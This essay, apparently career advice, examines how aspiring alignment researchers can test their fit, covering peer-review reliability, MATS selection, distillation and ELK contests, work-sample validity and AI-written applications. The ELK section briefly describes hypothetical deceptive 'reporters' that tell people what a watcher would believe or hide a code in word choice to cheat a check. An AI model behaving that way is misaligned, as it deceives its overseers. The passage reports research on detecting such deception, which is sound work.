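A second mentor might judge the same drafts differently. The best evidence on reliability, or how far judges give the same work the same mark, comes from academic peer review. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies of journal reviewers, covering 19,443 manuscripts. The average reliability of a single reviewer was 0.34, where 1 is perfect agreement. Roughly a third of the variation in marks reflected differences between manuscripts that reviewers agreed about, and the rest came from disagreement.

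For studies that recorded verdicts such as "accept" or "reject" instead of marks, Bornmann and colleagues found an average Cohen's kappa of 0.17. This statistic is 0 when reviewers agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Larger studies tended to find lower reliability, so the researchers considered the higher estimates less credible.

*Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal*, a study of a German medical journal, disputes this pessimistic view. Using a different version of kappa, it found substantial agreement about acceptance, though not about rejection, and it argues that the usual statistic understates how much reviewers agree. The choice of statistic matters most when nearly every verdict is the same. Two mentors who each endorsed 94% of scholars at random would agree about 89% of the time. Their agreement would look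 excellent as a raw percentage but would be zero after correcting for chance.

NeurIPS has twice tested whole committees instead of single reviewers. In 2014, programme chairs Cortes and Lawrence sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees, each of which made its own decision. They look back on the experiment in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer and colleagues repeated it on a larger scale in 2021.

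| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees reviewed | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 43 (26%) | 203 (23%) |
| Disagreement expected by chance | 37.5% | 35% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee turned down | 49% | 51% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 15% |
| Correlation between the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |

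The committees did better than chance, but a rerun of the process would have replaced about half of the accepted papers. They agreed least about which papers were best. In 2021 one committee picked 29 of the duplicated papers for special presentations and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists. For 24 papers, each committee was unanimous, but the two reached opposite decisions. So even when two or three experts have discussed a newcomer's essay and agree about it, other experts may not share their view.

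There is no clear sign that this has changed since. In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) used public review scores from ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, to simulate a second committee for each year from 2017 to 2025. He estimated that the two committees would have disagreed on 20–25% of papers, with no robust trend. The real figure may be somewhat higher, because when Huang tested the method on the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, excluding withdrawn papers, it predicted 22% disagreement and the actual figure was 27%.

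Cortes and Lawrence point out that agreement between experts would not prove them right, since two committees could agree perfectly by counting each paper's references. They therefore compared the 2014 scores with how often other researchers had cited the papers seven years later. The correlation between score and citations was only 0.05 for the 414 accepted papers, but 0.22 for the 680 rejected papers they could trace. They concluded that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

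*Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (2021) suggests a more ordinary explanation, that the accepted papers' scores varied little because the papers had already been selected. The same explanation applied to the doctoral students' GRE scores. In that case, the reviewers may have been better judges of good papers than the 0.05 suggests. Citations are also a rough measure of quality, and the most cited of the rejected papers had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

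Among the accepted papers, reviewers' confidence in their own reviews was the best predictor of citations, with a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspected that reviewers were more confident about papers that were clearly written. If so, clear writing helps a paper gain influence, which is encouraging for distillers. It also means that a mentor may feel very sure of their judgment of a newcomer mainly because the newcomer writes well.

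All of this evidence comes from machine-learning papers and journal manuscripts, whose reviewers can look at experiments or data. Conceptual essays usually have neither, so reviewers may agree about them even less. But a mentor who follows someone through several drafts has much more information than a reviewer with one paper. The figure of 0.34 is probably a fair guess for a single expert who reads one finished piece.

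### Asking more than one judge

Newcomers can do something about low reliability by asking several people. Take a single judge whose reliability is 0.34. Of the variation in that judge's marks, 0.34 comes from qualities of the work that other judges also see, and 0.66 from the judge's own tastes, mood and mistakes. If three judges mark independently and we average their marks, the shared part stays at 0.34. The individual parts partly cancel out and shrink to a third, 0.22. So:

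reliability of three judges = 0.34 ÷ (0.34 + 0.22) ≈ 0.61

A fourth judge would bring it to 0.67 and ten judges would bring it to 0.84, so the first two extra opinions help the most. The NeurIPS results fit this reasonably well. Each committee in 2014 had at least three reviewers per paper, and the two committees' average scores correlated at 0.55.

Reliability also limits how well a mark can predict anything. A standard result in test theory is that the correlation between a mark and later success can't exceed the square root of the mark's reliability, which is 0.58 for one judge and 0.78 for three. The actual correlation may be well below these limits.

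The calculation assumes that the judges don't influence each other. Three people who comment on the same document, each after reading the previous remarks, are closer to one and a half judges than to three. Averaging also can't remove a bias that all the judges share. If all three believe that one particular approach will solve alignment, they will agree about a critic of that approach, and their agreement will look like reliability. A newcomer who can find only three readers should try to include one who disagrees with the other two about the field.

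### How to ask for a verdict

In *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*, Rogers-Smith advises people to ask others for an honest opinion on whether they are on track to do good technical work, and to make it easy to say no. They can, for example, stress how helpful it would be to switch sooner to something they are better at, so that the mentor can give bad news as a favour. Rogers-Smith suggests asking at Effective Altruism Global conferences or talking to 80,000 Hours. It would be better to ask someone who has read the trial piece, since anyone else can only judge the newcomer's account of it.

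The wording matters as well. "Do you think I should keep going?" is close to the question that gave 94% of scholars a 7 or more. These should work better:

- **"Think of the last ten people whose work you read at this stage. Where would I come?"** A mentor can call everyone promising, but can't put everyone in the top three. If they have read only two others, the newcomer has learned how little experience the answer rests on.
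- **"If I spent the next six months on conceptual research, how likely is it that you'd want to work with me at the end, and what would you say for a typical person who asks you this?"** The second number shows whether 30% is a compliment.
- **"Would you rather see me do conceptual research, run experiments, or explain other people's work?"** The mentor can turn the newcomer down for one job by recommending another, which is easier than a plain no. The question also separates people who clarify ideas well from people who generate them.
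- **"Which of the ideas in the final draft came from you?"** The mentor may be too modest to mention this, and the newcomer may honestly have forgotten.
- **"Would someone who rejects your approach to alignment think this is good?"** If the answer is no, the newcomer should show the piece to such a person before drawing conclusions.
- **"What would my next piece have to contain to change your mind?"** A mentor with a definite opinion can usually name something, such as an objection they haven't heard before. One who can't answer may have been offering general encouragement.

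The newcomer should put these questions to each judge separately, and in writing if possible, because it is harder to be discouraging to someone's face. It also helps to ask before requesting a reference or a job from a mentor, because after that a frank answer about ability also implies whether the mentor will agree to the request.

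## What past trials say about prediction

Five experts could agree that a newcomer's distillation is excellent and all be wrong about what the newcomer will do next. A test of fit is useful only if people who write good trial pieces tend to do better research later than people who write bad ones. Psychologists call this predictive validity and usually report it as a correlation, where 0 means the trial results are no help in predicting later success and 1 means they predict it exactly.

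To measure how well trial pieces predict the quality of later research, someone would have to score pieces by a large group of newcomers, let all of them try research whatever their score, and judge that research a few years later. Nobody seems to have done this for conceptual alignment work. The closest evidence comes from two trials built around distillation, a contest for original proposals, and a large body of research on how employers choose staff.

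### Disagreement about what success is

A test's criterion is the later success it should predict. A company that tests typists can count how many words they type after it hires them. Conceptual alignment research has no agreed measure of success, and Karnofsky (2022), in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, worries that people could easily spend years making "fake progress" in it.

Every convenient measure would misjudge somebody:

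| Measure of success | Who would look better than they are | Who would look worse |
|---|---|---|
| A job in AI safety | Good engineers and managers | Independent researchers |
| A paper at a leading machine-learning conference | Experimenters | Conceptual researchers |
| A theorem or working code | Someone who proves something irrelevant | Someone who asks a question that others answer |
| Use of the idea by other researchers | Someone in a fashionable but mistaken area | Someone who is right too early |
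| A mentor's opinion | People who share the mentor's approach | People who reject it |

MATS has mostly relied on jobs, papers and mentors' opinions, as in the forecasts that Rocket and colleagues collected. A scholar could do excellent conceptual work without it leading to a paper or a job within a year.

Richard Ngo proposes a stricter standard in *AGI safety career advice*, where he tells junior researchers to assume that conceptual research is "useless until it cashes out in writing code or proving theorems", and that they will have to do this part themselves. His main exception is threat modelling, which means working out how advanced AI might lead to catastrophe. He recommends Carlsmith's work as an example, but thinks most threat modelling is too vague to be useful. He also says senior researchers may be able to think mainly at a high level once they have intuitions from hands-on work.

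By this standard, a critique of the counting argument might qualify under the exception, but a distillation of ELK would not count until its author trained a network or proved something. The standard helps newcomers because code can fail and proofs can contain errors, which gives them corrections that don't depend on anyone's opinion of them.

Ngo's own post contains part of a good case against using his rule as the criterion. He links to written critiques to explain why he thinks newcomers overrate certain lines of research. A critique that saves someone from working for two years on a bad idea is useful even if it contains no code or theorem. He also says that asking the right question is often more important than getting concrete results. For example, he says that asking for the best strategy in a formal two-player game was a large part of inventing game theory. The person who asks such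 a question may not be the one who answers it.

Theorems can also be irrelevant to an agenda's goal. Chan, Lang and Jenner formally proved several results in *Natural Abstractions* but still criticised the agenda's relevance to alignment. Someone who only counted those proofs would have judged the agenda a success.

Ngo could answer that his advice is about how juniors should spend their time, not how others should judge them afterwards. Beginners may be so bad at recognising important questions that they should all work on something that can visibly fail. This is plausible, and the advice could be right even though the criterion is too narrow. But whether it is right depends on how many beginners can already recognise an important question, which is one of the things a test of fit is meant to measure.

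### The trial that began MATS

In late 2021 the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) ran a trial for what became MATS. It asked the discussion leaders of an introductory course, AGI Safety Fundamentals, to name promising participants, interviewed those participants, and paid the ones it chose for six weeks of work at ten hours a week. They read through Evan Hubinger's reading list, and each wrote a "distillation and expansion" of a post they picked from a set Hubinger had selected. SERI MATS planned to publish 10 to 15 of these pieces between 7 and 17 December.

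Hubinger used the final piece to decide who would go on to a two-month research stage, where scholars would work on problems from a list he had written. The trial followed almost exactly the reasoning behind the advice to newcomers. The organisers also asked the public for votes and comments, and invited researchers Hubinger knew to get in touch if they liked a post and wanted to mentor its author.

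The trial was a sensible way to choose scholars, but it can't show how well the posts predicted research performance. People whom Hubinger turned down didn't reach the research stage, so nobody could see whether they would have done worse. He also chose the texts, mentored the writers, and was going to evaluate the research. If he valued the same qualities in the posts and the research, the trial would seem to predict success even if other researchers thought little of either.

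Public records show what a few participants did next. Ryan Kidd's *Introduction to inaccessible information*, dated 9 December 2021 and listed on LessWrong's *MATS Program* page, is apparently his trial piece. It has 27 points and six comments. According to his forum profile, *Ryan Kidd*, he became co-executive director of MATS in 2022 and its chief executive in 2026.

Kidd's career shows why the criterion for success matters. He may well have done more for alignment research than most people who took the trial, but he did it by running a programme that selects and supports other researchers. That makes him a striking success if the test was meant to find people who can contribute to the field, but little evidence of whether it worked if it was meant to find conceptual researchers. The trial also introduced him to the organisation he went on to lead, so his success may be partly due to being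 chosen, and not only to the ability that got him chosen.

MATS later surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of those, 78% said they were working on alignment, either in a job or internship (49%) or independently (29%). The share of all alumni working on alignment could be anywhere from about 36%, if none of the non-respondents were, to about 90%, if all of them were. "Independently" could also describe anyone from a well-funded researcher to someone between jobs who keeps up with the field.

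Even a complete survey of alumni would leave out the most useful comparison group, the people who narrowly failed to get in. If 70% of them had also found work in alignment, the selection would look much less impressive.

### The Berkeley Distillation Contest

The student group EA UC Berkeley ran a more open trial in spring 2022. Its *Calling for Student Submissions* listed testing people's fit for alignment work among the purposes of its contests, along with recruiting computer science students and helping promising ones become known. Entrants had to explain a piece of alignment research more clearly than the original and add a new example or application. They could also propose a further solution to the problem it discussed. The contest therefore mainly tested how well entrants could clarify existing research, and required them to extend it only slightly.

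One commenter on the announcement worried that people could easily write distillations that seem good but contain subtle mistakes, which only a specialist would catch. The organiser eventually found five judges who worked in alignment. The announcement had also promised to score "rigor of work", but this had disappeared from the final rubric, which had seven parts:

- depth of understanding;
- clarity of presentation;
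- concision and length;
- originality of insight;
- accessibility;
- an "X-factor", for which judges could add as many points as they liked if an entry was exceptional in some way the rubric missed;
- a subjective rating from 1 to 10 that ignored everything else.

Although 165 people filled in an interest form, the contest received only 48 separate entries. Two judges scored each entry. Because some judges mark more generously than others, the organiser divided each score by that judge's average, so 50 points from a judge who averaged 40 became 1.25. Nineteen entries scored above both judges' averages.

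Whether 19 is a lot depends on how many entries each judge put above average. Suppose each put half of them there. If the judges had marked at random, both would have put about a quarter of the entries, or 12, above average. If they had agreed perfectly, the number would have been 24. The result of 19 is a little over halfway between the two, which suggests fairly good agreement. Judges as unreliable as the average journal reviewer would both have put about 15 entries above average.

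But judges needn't put exactly half of the entries above average. A few terrible entries would pull a judge's average down and leave more than half above it. A few huge X-factor scores would have the opposite effect. If each judge puts a share *p* above average, we should expect 48 × *p*² entries above average with both judges by chance, and 48 × *p* with perfect agreement:

| Share above average with each judge | Above with both, by chance | Above with both, if judges always agree |
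|---|---|---|
| 40% | 8 | 19 |
| 50% | 12 | 24 |
| 60% | 17 | 29 |
| 63% | 19 | 30 |

So the same 19 entries could mean that the judges agreed almost perfectly or no more than chance. With only 48 entries, luck could also easily have moved the count by three in either direction. Resolving most of this uncertainty would require the individual scores, not just the published total.

### What happened to the Berkeley winners

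Adam Khoja, a Berkeley student, won the $2,500 first prize for distilling Wentworth's post on selection theorems, which are results about the kinds of agent a selection process tends to produce. The organiser then asked Wentworth for feedback and learned that Khoja was at about the right level for MATS. She took this as a sign that the contest could identify potential researchers "to at least some degree".

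Wentworth's opinion that the winner was good enough for MATS is weak evidence that the contest identified talent. If 20% of entrants were good enough, a contest that picked its winner at random would have had a 20% chance of picking one of them, while a perfect contest would have been certain to. His opinion would then favour the perfect contest by five to one. If half the entrants were good enough, it would favour it by only two to one. To estimate what share of entrants were good enough, he would have had to read some losing entries too, ideally without knowing which had lost. The winner had also just explained Wentworth's own work, which may have biased his judgement.

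Some of the winners went on to publish research. Khoja co-authored *Safetywashing* (2024), which examines whether AI safety benchmarks measure anything other than general capability. Gabriel Wu of Harvard, who came second, wrote *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) with Jacob Hilton of ARC. Both papers are real contributions to the field, but they rely heavily on experiments, so they are weaker evidence that the contest identified people who would be good at conceptual work in particular.

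The list of winners also includes Callum McDougal of Cambridge, who received $500. A Callum McDougall wrote *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* under Hubinger's mentorship for the first MATS programme. If they are the same person, his writing did well with two sets of judges. That would be mild evidence that such judgements are reliable, but it wouldn't tell us whether either set of judges could predict research ability.

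We should also expect winners to do better than other entrants even if the judges had picked them at random, because winning brings opportunities. The organiser reported that people had asked for the winners' details so they could invite them to events. She had also been able to point to the contest when others asked her to recommend students for mentoring. The contest was meant to create these opportunities, and that is a good aim, but they make its predictions partly self-fulfilling. A student who wins $500, gets invited to a conference and meets a mentor there may become a researcher for reasons that have little to do with the quality of the distillation.

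Of the 48 entries, 17 won money. If one entrant in ten would go on to do good conceptual research, a prizewinner's chance of doing so would therefore be at most 28%, even if every future researcher won a prize. First place could be much stronger evidence, because only one person received it, but we can't estimate how much stronger from one person.

### The ELK contest

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) ran a contest in early 2022 that tested something closer to original research. Entrants were asked to propose a way to train an AI to report honestly whether the diamond was still in the vault. *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 and set an unusually definite standard. A proposal won at least $5,000 if none of the counterexamples ARC had already described would break it. Entrants could also win by finding new counterexamples or otherwise clarifying the problem.

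Two groups of entries show how the standard worked. ARC calls the part of the AI that answers people's questions the reporter. An honest reporter's answers describe what happened to the diamond, while a bad reporter's answers describe whatever a person watching the screen would believe.

A bad reporter, unlike an honest one, gives the same answer whenever the screen looks the same, so the first group suggested rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. But a bad reporter can also vary its answers by choosing at random among all the stories that fit what the screen shows. ARC had already described this strategy, so even the best of these entries got only an honourable mention.

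The second group suggested rewarding a reporter if its answers helped another AI with a task such as working out the first AI's internal state. A bad reporter could cheat by hiding a code in its choice of words. Several entrants anticipated this and proposed removing everything from the answers except their meaning, or checking that the answers were consistent with one another. ARC had to imagine a reporter that hides its code in claims nobody can check, such as claims about the far side of the moon, to break these versions. It considered this a substantial new assumption and awarded prizes.

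The judges could therefore ask whether they needed a new counterexample to defeat an entry, which is a much more specific question than whether it showed depth of understanding. Judges of a distillation contest could partly copy this by listing the known misreadings of a text in advance and checking whether each entry avoids them.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals and gave 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won the $50,000 prize. Most entries explored approaches that ARC had already considered. In a test of fit, this counts against the entrants no more than rediscovering a known objection counts against a critic.

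Even this standard left a lot to judgement. ARC said it had made many "fuzzy judgment calls" and applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, and it warned that not winning a prize wasn't a consistent signal about a proposal's value. One entrant argued in the comments that the counterexample ARC had matched to their proposal didn't defeat it. Someone on ARC's side replied that they might have misunderstood the proposal and asked for a more precise description. A clearer entry might have prevented the misunderstanding, so the contest also rewarded clarity to some extent.

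According to Karnofsky, the contest was mostly a way to find people the Alignment Research Center (ARC) might hire. ARC had only two research staff at the time, and *ARC is hiring alignment theory researchers* announced that it wanted one or two more. The contest was therefore a large test for very few jobs, though it was also meant to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing.

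At least two winners went on to notable careers in the field. Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* lists $20,000 for Sam Marks and $10,000 for Hilton, who also shared a $5,000 prize with Holly Mandel. MATS's profile *Sam Marks* says he took part in MATS that summer and now leads a safety research team at Anthropic that works on honesty, auditing and oversight. Hilton was a researcher at OpenAI when he was interviewed for *AI Safety Concepts Writeup*, and later moved to ARC to work on ELK.

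Hilton won a prize for work on ELK and then got a job working on it, so in his case the contest seems to have done what ARC intended. But if he was already at OpenAI when he entered, his employer had identified his ability before ARC did. Marks might also have succeeded without a prize, and his may have helped his application to MATS. Knowing what happened to the people behind the 141 proposals that won nothing would be more informative. If many of them also lead research teams now, the contest was better at attracting able people than at distinguishing between them.

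The contest also identified Karnofsky, who wasn't looking for a research job. ARC would have awarded him $15,000 if he hadn't been on its board. He had a head start, because he had read a draft of the ELK report and asked its authors many basic questions. Still, he was a grantmaker and writer who described the work as getting "a little too into the weeds". His result suggests that persistent questioning can help a capable outsider produce prize-worthy work, but the contest couldn't measure whether it could support a research career.

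### How well work samples predict performance

Employers have much better data about a similar test, the work sample, in which applicants do a small part of the job. For example, a mechanic repairs an engine or a programmer fixes a bug. A distillation is a work sample for a distiller, but it covers only part of a conceptual researcher's job.

In *A Meta-Analysis of Work Sample Test Validity* (2005), Philip Roth, Philip Bobko and Lynn McFarland found an average correlation of 0.26 between work-sample results and job performance across the available studies. The correlation rose to 0.33 when they corrected for the unreliability of supervisors' performance ratings. A well-known earlier estimate was 0.54.

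One way to understand these numbers is to take 100 people who did better than the typical applicant on the test, and ask how many of them will also do better than the typical applicant in the job. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, the answers are:

| Correlation | Better than typical in the job, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50 |
| 0.26 | 58 |
| 0.33 | 61 |
| 0.54 | 68 |
| 1 | 100 |

A correlation of 0.33 is valuable to a company that hires thousands of people, because it means 61 good employees per 100 hires instead of 50. It is much less useful to one person deciding on a career. Someone who does well on a test like this has reason to be somewhat more optimistic, but 39 out of 100 people with similar results will perform below the median.

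The figure is an average over many tests and jobs. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* urges employers to consider both the average validity and how much it varies between studies. A distillation could be a better or worse test than the typical work sample, and nobody has the data to tell which.

### Why selected groups make a test look weaker

Selection made the doctoral students' GRE scores look less informative than they may have been. The same would happen to a distillation test if MATS asked every applicant for a distillation, admitted the best 15%, and two years later compared the scores of those admitted with the quality of their research.

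Psychologists call the problem range restriction, and they can calculate its size. If *r* is the correlation among all applicants, and *u* is the spread of scores among those admitted divided by the spread among all applicants, then:

correlation among those admitted = *ru* ÷ √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

If scores follow a bell curve and only the top 15% are admitted, *u* is about 0.44. A test with a true correlation of 0.50 would then show a correlation of only about 0.25 among the people admitted. An organiser who didn't know this might abandon a test that was working well.

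The participants in Hubinger's trial had already been selected through recommendations and interviews, so even a thorough follow-up might have understated how informative their trial pieces were. The Berkeley contest was open to any student, so a follow-up of all 48 entrants would be a fairer evaluation of the test, though the entrants had still selected themselves from the 165 people who showed interest.

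Researchers can run the formula backwards to estimate what the correlation would have been among all applicants, but they may correct for a restriction that never happened. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, argue that researchers had been doing this for decades. Many studies had tested people who already worked for a company, which hadn't necessarily used a similar test to hire them. Their scores could vary nearly as much as applicants' scores, in which case the correction made the test look better than it was.

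Such corrections can be large. The standard figure for tests of general cognitive ability was 0.51, compared with 0.28 before any correction. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* concludes that selection tests remain useful but predict performance considerably less well than psychologists had thought. Work samples stay at 0.33 in the revised estimates because Roth, Bobko and McFarland hadn't corrected for range restriction. Other specialists have objected that the revision removes too many corrections, so the true figures may be somewhat higher.

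The revision also changed the ranking of tests. *Is Cognitive Ability the Best Predictor of Job Performance*, an article from SIOP, the professional society for workplace psychologists, reports that structured interviews may be the best predictor. In these interviews, every applicant answers the same job-related questions and the interviewer marks the answers against a fixed standard. This gives some support to mentors who want to question newcomers about what they wrote, provided the mentors ask everyone roughly the same things.

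I would expect a single distillation to predict conceptual research less well than the average work sample predicts ordinary jobs.

Supervisors see their employees' work every week and usually know what good work looks like, whereas experts disagree about whether a conceptual result matters. A work sample also normally covers a job's central task, but writing a distillation doesn't involve finding a question to work on.

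Missing strong applicants matters more if a few people do most of the valuable work. *AGI safety career advice* describes success in alignment theory as even more "heavy-tailed" than in other kinds of alignment research, which means that a handful of successes matter far more than the rest. Suppose a programme admits the top 15% of applicants on a test that has a correlation of 0.33 with later research performance. If scores follow a bell curve, it will admit about 40% of the people who would have become the best 2% of researchers and reject the other 60%. Choosing at random would admit only 15% of them.

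### What applicants have to show now

MATS soon stopped relying on a common distillation exercise. For its winter 2022 programme, it asked applicants to answer difficult questions set by the mentor they wanted to work with, and assessed them on their answers and previous research. One stream, run by Nate Soares and Vivek Hebbar, let applicants choose between a set of shorter problems and a problem that began "Solve alignment given these relaxations". Questions like these are a more direct test than a distillation of whether someone can generate ideas. They also make applicants harder to compare, because each mentor sets a different test.

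By 2025, MATS selected applicants in several stages. Its *Summer 2025* page describes evaluations by track and by mentor, work tests for some applicants, and a questionnaire that MATS might send to their references. For the summer 2026 programme, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with Kidd, describes some tangible research output as a requirement "for practical purposes". The programme has also changed its name, and Kidd's profile now expands MATS as "Machine Alignment, Transparency, and Security".

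Asking applicants for previous research is sensible because it resembles the work they will do, but it limits who can take the test. In 2021 SERI gave newcomers a reading list, a mentor and pay for 60 hours, and then judged what they wrote. A newcomer who needs research output before applying has to find the time, the topic and the feedback without that help. Some people who could do conceptual research will fail at this stage because they don't have the time, and some mentors may not count a careful distillation as research output.

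MATS also told summer 2025 applicants not to use language models to write any part of their application unless a particular test or form allowed it. It monitored applications for this and warned that it might disqualify anyone who broke the rule.

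## How to run and read a trial when AI systems can draft the text

An essay is evidence about its author only if it is harder for unsuited people to produce than for suited people. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence analysed this kind of evidence as a signal. Anyone can improve their chances by putting more effort into a signal, but able people need less effort to produce it, so they are the ones who find it worthwhile. A clear distillation of Carlsmith's report used to take days, and someone who couldn't follow the report might never have finished one. Now anyone can get a readable one from an AI system within a minute.

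This is mainly a problem for people who judge a stranger's essay. Newcomers who are testing themselves know whether they used AI, though they may misjudge how much of the thinking was theirs.

### What happened to job applications

The best measurements of this effect come from freelance programmers. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied about 61,000 coding jobs that employers posted on Freelancer.com between January 2021 and July 2024. About 212,000 workers submitted 2.7 million applications, each with a price and a short written proposal. Galdin and Silbert used a language model to score the proposals on nine questions, such as whether the applicant understood the goal of the job. They set the tailoring scores to zero when a worker had pasted in an old proposal almost unchanged. They measured effort as the time between opening the job post and applying.

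Before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher on tailoring helped a worker's chances of being hired as much as a $26 price cut, on jobs worth $30 to $250. Tailoring was a useful signal because workers who put more effort into applying wrote better-tailored proposals and were also more likely to complete the job. After language models spread, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted whether a worker would complete the job. Among workers who used the platform's own AI writing tool, those who put in less effort tended to send better-tailored proposals.

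Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market in which employers learn nothing from written proposals. The most able fifth of workers got hired 19% less often than before, and the least able fifth 14% more often. These figures are simulated rather than observed in real hiring, and they rely on estimates of each worker's ability inferred from the price and effort the worker chose.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, used data from the same platform, so their study is only a partial check. They found that the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52% after the AI tool arrived. In an earlier version of the paper, they reported that workers who had written badly without the tool improved the most. Employers began to rely more on work histories, which newcomers to alignment don't have.

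In an interview about his paper *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Bo Cowgill argues that AI help can either blur differences in skill or make them clearer, depending on the conditions. For example, if the most able people gain the most from AI, their lead grows. But *Labor market signals* (2026), a study of cover letters, found that language models mainly helped weaker applicants. Their letters improved mostly in standard passages that had little influence on recruiters, so these applicants didn't get more interviews.

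Before ChatGPT, freelancers spent about a minute and a half on an average application, so these findings apply only loosely to an essay that takes weeks. A mentor can also ask the writer questions. But a forum reader who sees only the finished essay is in much the same position as those employers.

### How well AI systems handle conceptual arguments

The better an AI's arguments are, the more an unsuited writer can gain from using it. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, collected 951 critiques of texts on subjects such as AI safety, decision theory and ethics, and rated them by hand. Language models wrote about half of the critiques, and those were disproportionately weak. But the researchers deliberately included many critiques that AI judges disagreed about or rated too highly, so this isn't a fair sample of what models write.

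One of the texts claims to derive a moral conclusion from factual premises. Its argument is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique was that the first premise already contains an "ought". But that premise is only about what somebody believes, and three researchers gave the critique 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, while Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, gave it 0.9. A better critique is that the second premise is the moral one, because it commits us to doing whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks we ought to do. A newcomer who relied on the model's judgement could have spent a week developing the wrong objection.

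Newer models are better at this. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) combined a larger version of the dataset with tests of consistency and decision theory. They estimated the highest achievable score at about 91. In August 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6, and scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024. The score for the argument-rating part is the correlation between a model's ratings and the experts', multiplied by 100, according to Epoch AI. The highest achievable score on that part is about 85, and Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated that models would start to reach it in about a year.

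The index measures how well models judge critiques, not how well they write them. There is even less evidence on how well models explain arguments. RIET Lab's *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* describes a test of whether models can recover the premises and conclusions of well-known moral arguments. Even a perfect score would show only that a model can do the parts of a distillation that a careful paraphraser can manage.

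Letting an AI system mark the trial is also risky. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports that an open model, Qwen 3.6-27B, gave at least 0.9 out of 1 to 29% of the worthless critiques written by models and 10% of those written by people. Some of the gap may be due to how the critiques got into the dataset. After training on expert ratings, Qwen gave no worthless critique such a high mark. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, was a better judge overall. An AI's praise is therefore better evidence of quality than it was in 2025, but fluent text can still mislead some judges.

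### Current rules on AI text

LessWrong tightened its rules on AI text in March 2026. Authors must put text in a labelled block if a language model wrote or substantially edited it, even if they revised it afterwards. The site automatically rejects posts that score too high on an AI-text detector, including posts by established users. First-time writers may not submit any AI text.

The moderators' main reason is that readers treat a post as testimony about what its author believes. When someone asks why the author is so confident of a claim, the author may realise that they aren't, and that the sentence sounded confident because a model wrote it. In the comments, a member of the site's team said they were surprised by how badly people judge whether they really stand behind AI-edited text. Experienced users made the mistake too, though less often than new ones.

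The EA Forum is more permissive. Since July 2026, it has scanned all new posts and labelled those that seem partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written (Tremlett and Francis, 2026, *EA Forum LLM-use policy*). It had previously asked authors to disclose AI use, but some posted low-effort AI text and claimed to have edited it heavily.

MATS's *Frequently asked questions* extends the existing ban on AI-written applications to the fellowship that starts in January 2027. But for its Residency, a separate programme for longer-term work, MATS welcomes AI use if applicants disclose it. Reviewers then treat it as one factor in judging how much the application reflects the applicant's own thinking.

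Many people appear to ignore the stricter kind of rule. MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* reports that a detector flagged at least one answer from 772 of 2,104 applicants (37%) in summer 2026. Mentors later ranked 5.1% of the applicants flagged on one question that nearly everyone answered, and 9.7% of those not flagged on it. Reviewers may have penalised AI text, or the flagged answers may have been worse. The detector can also wrongly flag people who only used AI to correct their English.

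MATS used language models to screen and score those applications before mentors saw them. The AI graders didn't obviously favour AI text, since flagged applicants averaged 1.47 on the combined score and the others averaged 1.69.

The main weakness of the forum rules for a test of fit is that they cover only the wording. An author can get every argument and example in a LessWrong post from a language model and still comply with the policy by writing the sentences themselves. That may satisfy readers, but a mentor learns almost nothing about whether the author can find a missing step.

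### Whether the ability is still worth having

In early 2025, an Anthropic job application form encouraged employees to use AI at work but asked applicants not to use it in their applications, so that the company could evaluate their "non-AI-assisted communication skills" (quoted in Willison, 2025). This is consistent, because an ability can remain useful even if a piece of writing no longer shows that the applicant has it.

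AI may make human ability in conceptual research less valuable. Cooper and colleagues expect that once models match human experts at work that reduces AI risk, the models might produce far more than people do unaided. Someone who needs two years to become good at conceptual research could arrive too late to contribute much.

On the other hand, AI training relies on abundant data and reliable feedback, and conceptual questions rarely provide either. Models also tend to be worse at tasks whose results nobody can check by experiment or proof. As models produce more arguments, someone has to decide which ones to trust. MATS lists keeping AI-assisted research checkable as one of the areas it most wants its Residency to support.

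Writing clear explanations will probably lose value as a skill sooner than noticing that an argument fails. A trial should therefore give little credit for polish. It should also be short, since nobody can say with much confidence what the job will involve in two years.

### The trial, step by step

The following trial takes 45 hours, or about six weeks at seven or eight hours a week. The hours are guesses, and the total is less than half of the 100 hours Rogers-Smith suggested.

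| Step | Hours | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Choose an argument, find a judge and write down the rules | 3 | The rules, and what the writer already knows about the subject |
| Read the argument and restate it unaided | 8 | The untouched first draft, and each place where the writer got stuck |
| Ask someone who holds the view to check the restatement | 2 | Their corrections, word for word |
| Write a critique | 12 | Objections the writer dropped, and why |
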